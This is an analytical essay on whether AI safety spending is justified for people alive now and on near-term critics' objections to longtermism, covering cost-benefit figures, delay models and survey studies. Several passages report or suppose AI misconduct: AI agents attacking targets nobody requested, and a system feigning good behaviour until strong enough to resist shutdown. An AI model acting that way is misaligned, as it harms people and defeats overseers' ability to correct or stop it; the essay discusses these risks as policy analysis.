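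Shulman and Thornley price those lives using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. That is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and the department's main figure was $11.8 million. At $7 million each, the 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to Americans who were alive in 2025, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

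These are cautious choices, but the figure of 0.1 percentage points for the reduction in risk is a guess. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They think 1 in 200 is a better estimate. If their other figures are unchanged, the package fails the test when the true number is below about 1 in 1,600.

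Spending on AI looks like better value than the package as a whole. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a small part of the total, although AI is the largest of the three risks. By their method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century comes to about 1% per decade, so the money would have to cut that risk by about one part in 680. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would cut the risk by one part in 100.

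The package passes this test, but bednets save lives for less money. The package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves. Counting deaths worldwide, a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives at $80,000 each, twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Shulman and Thornley have a good argument about what a government should do for its own citizens, but a donor who can give to any cause still has to estimate the risk from AI and how much her money would reduce it.

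### What can a government ask of its citizens?

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists in politics should ask only for a policy based on cost-benefit analysis. They believe the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots" because, if the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth an extreme sacrifice by people now alive. A government that accepted this might pay researchers large salaries to give up slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Most voters would turn against such a government, so no democracy could keep the policy going.

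They also think longtermists would lose little by accepting the more modest policy, because the best measures against existential risk already pass the test and further measures achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. The risk of existential catastrophe is then 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

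This example shows why returns fall, but a strong longtermist might not be satisfied with the 0.25% risk that remains after both measures. With 10¹⁴ future people, that is an expected loss of 250 billion lives, so she would want to spend far more on reducing it than a government using cost-benefit analysis would.

Ord disagrees that longtermism demands too much. He argues that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad, including views based on what we owe to earlier generations. Someone can also think that people matter equally whenever they live, but that there are limits to what a government may force some people to sacrifice for others. Similarly, most people who think foreigners matter as much as their compatriots don't conclude that their country should give nearly everything away. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that the world, which was spending less than 0.001% of its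 output on existential risk, should spend at least a hundred times more, and perhaps eventually 1%.

Shulman and Thornley reply that they are criticising only the argument from the enormous number of good lives to come. They accept that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but complain that a government can't use these to work out how much risk it should expect to remove for each $1 billion. Ord's 1% does look more like a reasonable compromise than the result of a calculation. But he is right that the extreme conclusions come from combining the total view with a duty to do whatever is best, and a longtermist can reject that duty. The two sides' budgets also aren't far apart. Ord reckons that $400 billion is about 2% of America's annual output, so over ten years it comes to 0.2% a year.

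Shulman and Thornley allow concern for future generations to affect policy through citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what people would give up to honour their moral commitments. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, for example, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and then rebuild. Refuges would save very few of the people now alive, so they would be hard to justify without this altruistic willingness to pay.

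Longtermists are free to raise the sum by persuading people. In a 2019 survey by Schubert and colleagues, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than ours. But respondents didn't have to pay anything to agree, and they might not be willing to pay $5 a year. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to respect the sum, whatever its size, in private lobbying as well as in public, because voters who suspect them of wanting more may exclude them altogether.

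### If advanced AI comes soon

Shulman and Thornley spread Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk evenly over the century, so only about one percentage point falls in the next ten years. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, nearly all of the risk may fall in that decade, and preventing it would be up to ten times as valuable to people now alive.

Forecasts differ widely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that some of the company's researchers had warned days earlier that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other forecasts give much later dates. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave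 a 50% chance that by 2059 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey came before most of the progress that worries Amodei.

Even 2059 is within most people's lifetimes. The median person alive today is a little over 30 and would be in their mid-sixties by then. A 10% risk of extinction in 2059 is therefore a large risk to present people, though each would lose fewer years than if it came in 2030. A government that discounts future benefits at 7% a year would count preventing it at about a tenth of its full value, compared with half for a benefit ten years away. The risk would fall mainly on people not yet born only if dangerous AI were likely to take most of a century to arrive.

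So a critic can't dismiss AI safety just by saying that we should care about people today rather than people in the year 3000. She has to argue that the risk this century is low, or that the spending won't reduce it. The second argument is somewhat stronger if advanced AI is coming soon, because research that starts now would have less time to produce results. For example, a project that needs ten years may not prevent any harm if advanced AI is three years away.

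### How much to spend, and on which dangers

Two funders who agree that the risk from AI is 10% and that the first $1 billion is well spent may still disagree about when to stop. A funder who counts only living people should switch to funding bednets once the next $1 billion would prevent fewer than 1 in 3,200 catastrophes, while one who also counts 10¹⁴ future people should continue until it would prevent fewer than 1 in 40 million.

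People who don't share Parfit's view that the last 1% of deaths matter most would also give nuclear war more weight relative to AI, so they have much more reason to fund arms control alongside AI safety. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. If a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 250 million, about a third of the 800 million expected from a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If only existential catastrophes count, nuclear war is just a hundredth as important as AI.

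### The cost of waiting

In these cases, caring about future people makes a funder want more safety, or a different kind. But safety may also require delay, and people who are old or ill might die before advanced AI could help them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines this conflict from the point of view of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

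His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, everyone who survives the launch has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

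which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so a fair comparison has to give later years less weight. The threshold also depends on extraordinary medical success. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one in three.

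The more useful models include the option of delaying superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk. In most of these models, the best delay for people alive today is a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A long delay is unnecessary if safety research progresses very fast and pointless if it progresses very slowly. Discounting later years at 3% lengthens the best delay, while assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good shortens it.

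Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore often favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years. If safety tests are available, he recommends using their results to decide when to launch, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on them.

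Bostrom's models overstate the harm of a short delay because they exaggerate how many people would die during it. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1 in 40, or 2.5%, chance of dying each year. But about 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.8% of the world's population, less than a third of the rate he uses. The actual rate is lower because the world's population is fairly young, and most people's risk of death comes later.

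A rougher calculation using the actual death rate shows how much it matters whether we count future people. Suppose the risk is 10%, 62 million people would die during a one-year delay, and superintelligence, if it went well, would have saved them all. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a tenth of those deaths, about 0.07 points would be enough. If we also count 10¹⁴ future people, a reduction of less than one in a million is enough, even if AI would have saved all 62 million. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" that very long delays could be best for humanity's long-term future if they reduced existential risk. He leaves that perspective out of his 2026 models and doesn't claim that they settle what we should do.

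Many people alive today would also object to being told that faster AI development is in their interest. Olle Haggstrom, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, worries that AI may kill him before he is 65, and he finds the case for accelerating it "abhorrent" under present circumstances. People also care what happens to their children and to humanity after they die. A model that counts only their expected years of life leaves this out, though altruistic willingness to pay would include it.

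### What the 2026 calls to slow AI appeal to

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't ask for a pause.

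One reason, quoted by Reece (2026), is that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" and to strengthen oversight, so that it can realise AI's potential. This reason doesn't favour either present people or future generations. A longtermist could sign for the sake of people born in a million years, and a colleague could sign because she wants her own children to grow up.

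In his September essay, Amodei appeals more directly to the interests of people alive now. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The dangers he lists are loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. His worry that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet comes from the OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Someone with no interest in the far future could accept all of these reasons.

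Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the risk is 10%, a two-year delay would have to lower it by about 1.4 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive, even if AI could otherwise have saved everyone who died during the delay. If Amodei is right about what the extra time would achieve, the delay is justified without counting the benefits to future generations.

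In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits, developers can build it safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

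A long delay is harder to justify by its benefits to present people. On the same assumptions as before, a ten-year delay would deprive about 620 million people of the chance of a much longer life. To be worthwhile for people now alive, the delay has to reduce the risk from 10% to about 2.4%, or from 50% to 46%. So someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill us can support a ten-year delay without being a longtermist, but someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects research to halve it would need to count future people too to support it.

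## What do advocates of near-term AI governance object to?

Someone who cares only about people alive today may still put AI safety first if she thinks AI is likely enough to kill them. Most advocates of near-term AI governance doubt that it is, or think nobody can know. Many also object to the people who make the argument and to how much influence they have.

### Who holds this view and what they want

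In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru and others about the risks of large language models. Within days Gebru and her co-authors objected in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute she founded. They wrote that the letter ignored harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media were spreading prejudice, and a few people were gaining power. They called for laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

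Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute in New York in 2017, have made similar complaints. Baum (2018) reports in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that Crawford, in a 2016 article, called worry about superintelligence a distraction from sexism and racism in systems already in use. Whittaker has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "ghost story".

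The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but they object to treating superintelligence as inevitable and to calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs everything else. By "longtermism" they mean the view that far-future effects should dominate our decisions, which is close to strong longtermism, so a plain longtermist could agree with much of what they write. They want assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights that involve the people affected, and research on particular places. For example, AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation didn't protect regional candidates effectively in German and Swiss elections.

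In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually and stay under human control, as earlier technologies did. If they are right, discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than an AI takeover. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. For example, they recommend better spam filters and browser warnings to counter AI-written phishing emails, because a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's.

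These critics wouldn't all support the same law. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, praises the EU's AI Act for setting concrete rules on systems such as hiring software. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it may be a mistake to call a whole field such as hiring "high-risk", because a program that chooses whom to hire is much more dangerous than one that reads scanned forms. They would mostly regulate how people use AI, whereas Bender, Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors put the responsibility on the companies that build it.

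### Is the evidence good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to restricting AI because it might cause a catastrophe runs roughly as follows:

1. A government may restrict people's freedom because of a risk only if it can justify its estimate of that risk to reasonable people who doubt it.
2. Such a justification requires either a record of similar events or a precise model of how the event would happen.
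3. For an AI catastrophe we have neither.
4. So governments shouldn't restrict AI because of estimates of catastrophic risk.

Estimates of AI risk are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude, whereas car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players can work out the odds from the cards. Loi and colleagues add that polling many AI scientists only collects more judgements.

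Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help us find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. This example supports AI safety research, since the astronomers were right to keep measuring, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks. Their argument is a reason to oppose some frontier governance, such as licences for developers or bans on publishing models, but not alignment research.

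The second premise is also too strict as stated. In 1969 NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon, although it had no record of lunar microbes and no good model of what they might do. The precaution was reasonable because it confined three men for only a few weeks. A ban on powerful AI models would affect far more people, so it needs better evidence, but not necessarily the kind that insurers have.

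Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, makes a case for concern that doesn't depend on a precise probability. He argues that we could build machines, perhaps soon, that are much better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world. Unless we take great care, their goals may conflict with ours, and nobody has a convincing plan for preventing this. He thinks it would be reckless to treat uncertainty as a reason to assume that such machines are decades away. He also complains that critics rarely explain which step of this argument is wrong.

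Narayanan and Kapoor expect a dangerous system to fail easy tests long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Häggström worries that a sufficiently capable system would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, which developers can address partly by using AI to detect it. They also think secure infrastructure would protect us from misaligned systems as well as from criminals. The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that controlling AI systems isn't enough if they aren't aligned.

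Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss a related hope, that people will have several chances to intervene before AI can destroy them. They agree that people will have such chances before anyone builds a superintelligence. After that, they think it could manipulate people and acquire resources without our help, so we couldn't count on switching it off. On this view, the 2023 letter was an attempt to use one of the early chances.

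Loi and colleagues suggest that longtermists also overlook a slower route to disaster. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and societies that can no longer cooperate might then fail to deal with existential threats. They think this is about as plausible as catastrophe through misaligned AI, though they admit that more research is needed on whether longtermists neglect such routes. If they are right, near-term governance could be one of the best ways to protect the far future. But this route has no track record or precise model either, so anyone who dismisses AI takeover for that reason should dismiss this one too. A better defence of near-term rules is that the harms they address are already happening.

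### Who benefits from warnings about extinction?

Another objection concerns the companies:

1. Warnings about superintelligence make AI sound immensely powerful and concern harms that nobody has caused yet.
2. Such warnings attract investment and let companies look responsible without answering for the harm they do now.
3. Policymakers should distrust warnings that benefit the people who give them.
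4. So policymakers should pay less attention to superintelligence and more to who is responsible for present harms.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said that the 2023 letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters" of the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In their statement for DAIR, she and her co-authors objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which they said shifts responsibility from a system's builders to the system itself. Loi and colleagues think superintelligence is a convenient worry for companies because either people keep control of AI and profits are safe, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter.

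Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that profited from such warnings would have little reason to do that. Swoboda and colleagues also think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment in AI and the growing fear of it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the matter, but that doesn't make the reply wrong, any more than the companies' interests make their warnings false.

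Loi and colleagues' dilemma also leaves out the outcomes between safe profits and extinction. An AI system that shut down a country's hospitals could bankrupt its developer, and a rule that delayed new models by two years would cost companies a lot of money. Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger complaint, arguing that licences and bans on open models would reduce competition. A policymaker should be more suspicious of a company that asks for a licence only three firms could afford than of one that asks to be liable for damage its products cause.

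Regulators can also hold the same company responsible for both biased hiring software and a model that helps someone attack a power grid. The objection would be more serious if warnings about extinction took attention away from present harms, but two preliminary studies that Häggström cites suggest that they do not.

Häggström says that safety researchers rarely ask AI ethicists to stop their work, whereas many ethicists want talk of existential risk to stop. He places himself mostly on the safety side. He also speculates about his opponents' psychology, suggesting, for instance, that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. This speculation is no better an argument than the claim that safety researchers are helping companies avoid blame.

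### Who may speak for future people?

Some critics would object to longtermists' influence even if the estimates of risk were sound:

1. People affected by a decision should have a say in it, either directly or through representatives they can replace.
2. Future people can't choose representatives, and those who claim to speak for them are a small group with a great deal of money.
3. So this group shouldn't have special influence over AI policy on behalf of future people.

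Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors say the decisions should not be made by technology executives or by academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. They say the people who have a say should include immigrants who face automated border controls, gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs.

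The argument gives a good reason to limit what donors can buy, though a fellowship is evidence only that a foundation had access to a senator's office, not that the access changed his mind. Nor does the argument show that governments should ignore future people. Nobody has authorised environmental groups to speak for people born in 2300 either, but that is a poor reason to let a company bury nuclear waste carelessly. Future people can't vote, so present voters have to decide how much to do for them, and longtermists, like anyone else, may try to persuade those voters. Shulman and Thornley follow this principle when they propose spending only what citizens would give up for future generations. Hendrycks, who worries about extinction himself, also wants to stop a few people at AI companies from overriding the public.

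Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related problem about people alive now. They say that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think many opponents of California's AI safety bill saw it as overstepping in this way. But the principle can also count against developers. If some of a company's own researchers believe that its technology could kill everyone, other people can reasonably object that protecting the company's freedom exposes them to a risk they never agreed to.

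### Can longtermism excuse harm to people alive now?

The moral objection can be put like this:

1. On longtermists' estimates, a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost anything we could do for people alive today.
2. So longtermism could justify neglecting those people or violating their rights.
3. No acceptable guide to policy would justify this.
4. So longtermism isn't an acceptable guide to policy.

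Loi and colleagues say that justice and human dignity can't be quantified, so decisions based on calculation give them too little weight. Baum, who tries to be fair to both sides, gives the example of biased software that has led to harsher prison sentences for African Americans. This may have little effect on the distant future, so someone concerned only with the long term might ignore it. He finds it ironic that the same principle of equality can lead one person to oppose racial bias and another, who extends the principle to all future lives, to neglect it.

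Longtermists can reject the claim about rights if, like Greaves and MacAskill, they accept that some prohibitions hold whatever the stakes. They can then say that a government may not imprison innocent people to reduce the risk of extinction.

Neglect is harder to rule out. A foundation that funds alignment research violates nobody's rights, although the money could have paid for lawyers for people sentenced unjustly. But every choice of cause neglects someone, and a foundation that paid for the lawyers would neglect children who need bednets. Governments differ because they run the courts. If a judge relies on biased software, the state does the harm itself, and it can't excuse this by pointing to the good it does elsewhere.

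CEPS also complains that longtermists prioritize only human survival and overlook dangers such as pandemics. This is inaccurate. Greaves and MacAskill compare work on AI with work on pandemics and asteroids, and MacAskill thinks that improving the future may matter as much as surviving.

### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extend the moral objection to the history of the ideas. They invented the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of movements with overlapping members. (Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to enhance human abilities and lengthen life.) In their 2024 paper, they argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth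 century. They claim that racist, classist and ableist attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. As a result, they say, AI systems harm marginalised groups while their makers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". They want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

The origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of regression, which researchers who study racial discrimination now use routinely. The history also isn't evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Effective altruists who buy bednets and extropians who hope to live forever have very different aims, even if some of them know each other.

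But the history could still be a reason for caution. Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on which futures are desirable. If nearly everyone making that judgment comes from the same few universities and companies, they may mistake their own preferences for humanity's. A disabled person might reasonably ask whether a future without disability would count as a success. This is an objection to letting a narrow group define a good future, and it gives little reason to oppose preventing everyone's death.

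Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of digging up old connections to discredit their opponents and of unfairly shortening a quotation from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had said he considered being replaced by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the end of the sentence, in which Hinton said that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

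He does find some support for another of Torres's claims, that people who worry about AI safety and people who want to develop AI as fast as possible are on the same side. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, yet their companies kept racing to develop AI. Torres expects even people who now want to slow down to join the race once they think they have solved alignment, and some of them may. For now, though, Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI, which is close to the AI Futures Project's call for a pause.

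### Do the two sides disagree about facts or values?

Research might bring critics and longtermists closer if they mainly disagree about how AI works, but better forecasts won't help much if they want different things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the source of disagreements about AI risk using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technology executives. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes.

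Language models broke each opinion into a conclusion and its premises. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 combined their answers. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values, and added premises that a speaker seemed to take for granted. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

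The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic, even if the speakers had never met. They examined 9,182 pairs on existential risk and found that 82% reached incompatible conclusions. In these, they looked for "root" disagreements, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled another one. The table compares how often each type of premise was a root disagreement with how often speakers used it.

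| Type of premise | Existential risk: root disagreements | Existential risk: all premises | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: all premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk were about causes and forecasts, and about a ninth were about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually while people develop countermeasures, whereas Yampolskiy thinks we would get no second chance after a failure. When guests discussed friendships and romances with AI, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements. But that sample was small, and the difference between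 that share and how often speakers appealed to values wasn't statistically significant.

The study is better evidence about whether people expect an AI catastrophe than about what they think deserves priority. Suppose one guest says that AI may kill everyone, and another says that biased software is ruining lives. These claims don't contradict each other, so Koçak and colleagues wouldn't count this as a disagreement, even if each guest thinks the other's cause should get less money. LeCun also isn't an advocate of near-term governance. Häggström classes him with those who fear that regulation will slow AI down. The models had to infer more than 40% of the value premises, and they could have missed others. Still, the results suggest that the objection about evidence matters more than the angrier exchanges about ideology may make it seem.

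### The argument in autumn 2026

The September 2026 calls to slow AI didn't rely on arguments about people in the distant future, so objections to longtermist arithmetic are largely irrelevant to them. The objections about evidence, company interests and legitimate authority still apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor had restated their objections that May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in response to a writer who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies can release. Downes, who doesn't really agree with them, quotes their objections that such measures tend to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass normal processes of governance.

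By September, the unrequested attacks by OpenAI's agents had made the first of these objections weaker than it was in May. The attacks did real harm without anyone having to trust the agents with an important decision. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attacks call for better security rather than a slower pace for everyone. A general slowdown would also restrict developers whose systems have attacked nobody. But the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort, which it could do through ordinary laws and treaties.

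Amodei wants to develop AI more slowly, which makes it harder to accuse him of exaggerating the danger to sell it. But Anthropic is one of the leading companies, and an industry-wide slowdown might help it stay ahead of smaller rivals, depending on the rules.

### Attempts to reconcile the two sides

Baum suggested in 2018 that people concerned about near-term AI and those concerned about long-term AI should stop arguing with each other. He thought the more important division was between researchers who want AI to benefit society and those who pursue it for its intellectual interest. Those who want to benefit society could work together to change the norms of their profession, study how to make any AI system more beneficial, and promote policies that improve the effects of AI now and later. He recommended often emphasising near-term AI, because policymakers and other researchers are more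 interested in it.

In a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also stressed the connections between near-term and long-term concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a broad definition of AI safety that would cover both. They argue that the boundaries of a field affect whom politicians treat as an expert, so discussions of AI safety should include people who study bias and privacy as well as people who study catastrophes.

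Häggström wants an alliance against those who would let companies develop AI without restrictions. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who pointed out in 2022 that the leading companies didn't know how to control their systems. Both people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them need this to change. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but recommends using it less in public, since it is simpler to tell people that they and their families are in danger. This would remove the objection about speaking for future people, but it wouldn't persuade a critic who thinks the danger is imaginary.

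Some policies would suit both sides because they don't require agreement about the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor list measures that should help whatever happens with AI, including protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reports of serious incidents, and more technical expertise in government.

Funding is a harder problem because, as Swoboda and colleagues concede, some work on present harms, such as removing biased material from training data, might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. Funders still have to choose between such work and preventing catastrophe, however broadly they define safety. Loi and colleagues doubt that the two sides can have a real dialogue while longtermists use a method that nearly always ranks extinction first.

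Some policies also reduce one danger but increase another, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work. If a company lets anyone download a powerful model, smaller firms can compete with the company and independent researchers can study the model, so people who fear a monopoly usually favor release. But nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous, so people who fear losing control of AI want to prevent its release.

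## Does attention to extinction risk displace action on present harms?

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assume that one concern grows at the other's expense. This is possible, because readers, foundations and parliaments have limited time and money, but interest in one danger of a technology can also raise interest in its others. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grunewald (2023) criticizes people on both sides for asserting their view without looking for evidence. He quotes Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who said that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

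We can test separately whether attention to extinction risk draws public concern, money and lawmaking away from present harms. For public concern, the test is whether people who read warnings about extinction then worry less about biased software or job losses.

Spending on extinction risk displaces funding for work on present harms only if funders give less to that work than they otherwise would have, so growth in extinction-risk spending alone doesn't show displacement. The best evidence would be a foundation that cut its grants for work on present harms to pay for alignment research. Growth in grants for present harms would be weak evidence against displacement, since they might otherwise have grown faster.

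In lawmaking, evidence of displacement would be a rule on present harms that legislators dropped, weakened or delayed to make room for a rule on catastrophic risk. The claim of displacement looks weaker if they pass both rules, or if they delay the rule on present harms for an unrelated reason.

### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives reduce public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The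 researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Reading headlines about extinction raised their rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. A negative number would support the claim that talk of extinction distracts from those harms.

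| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

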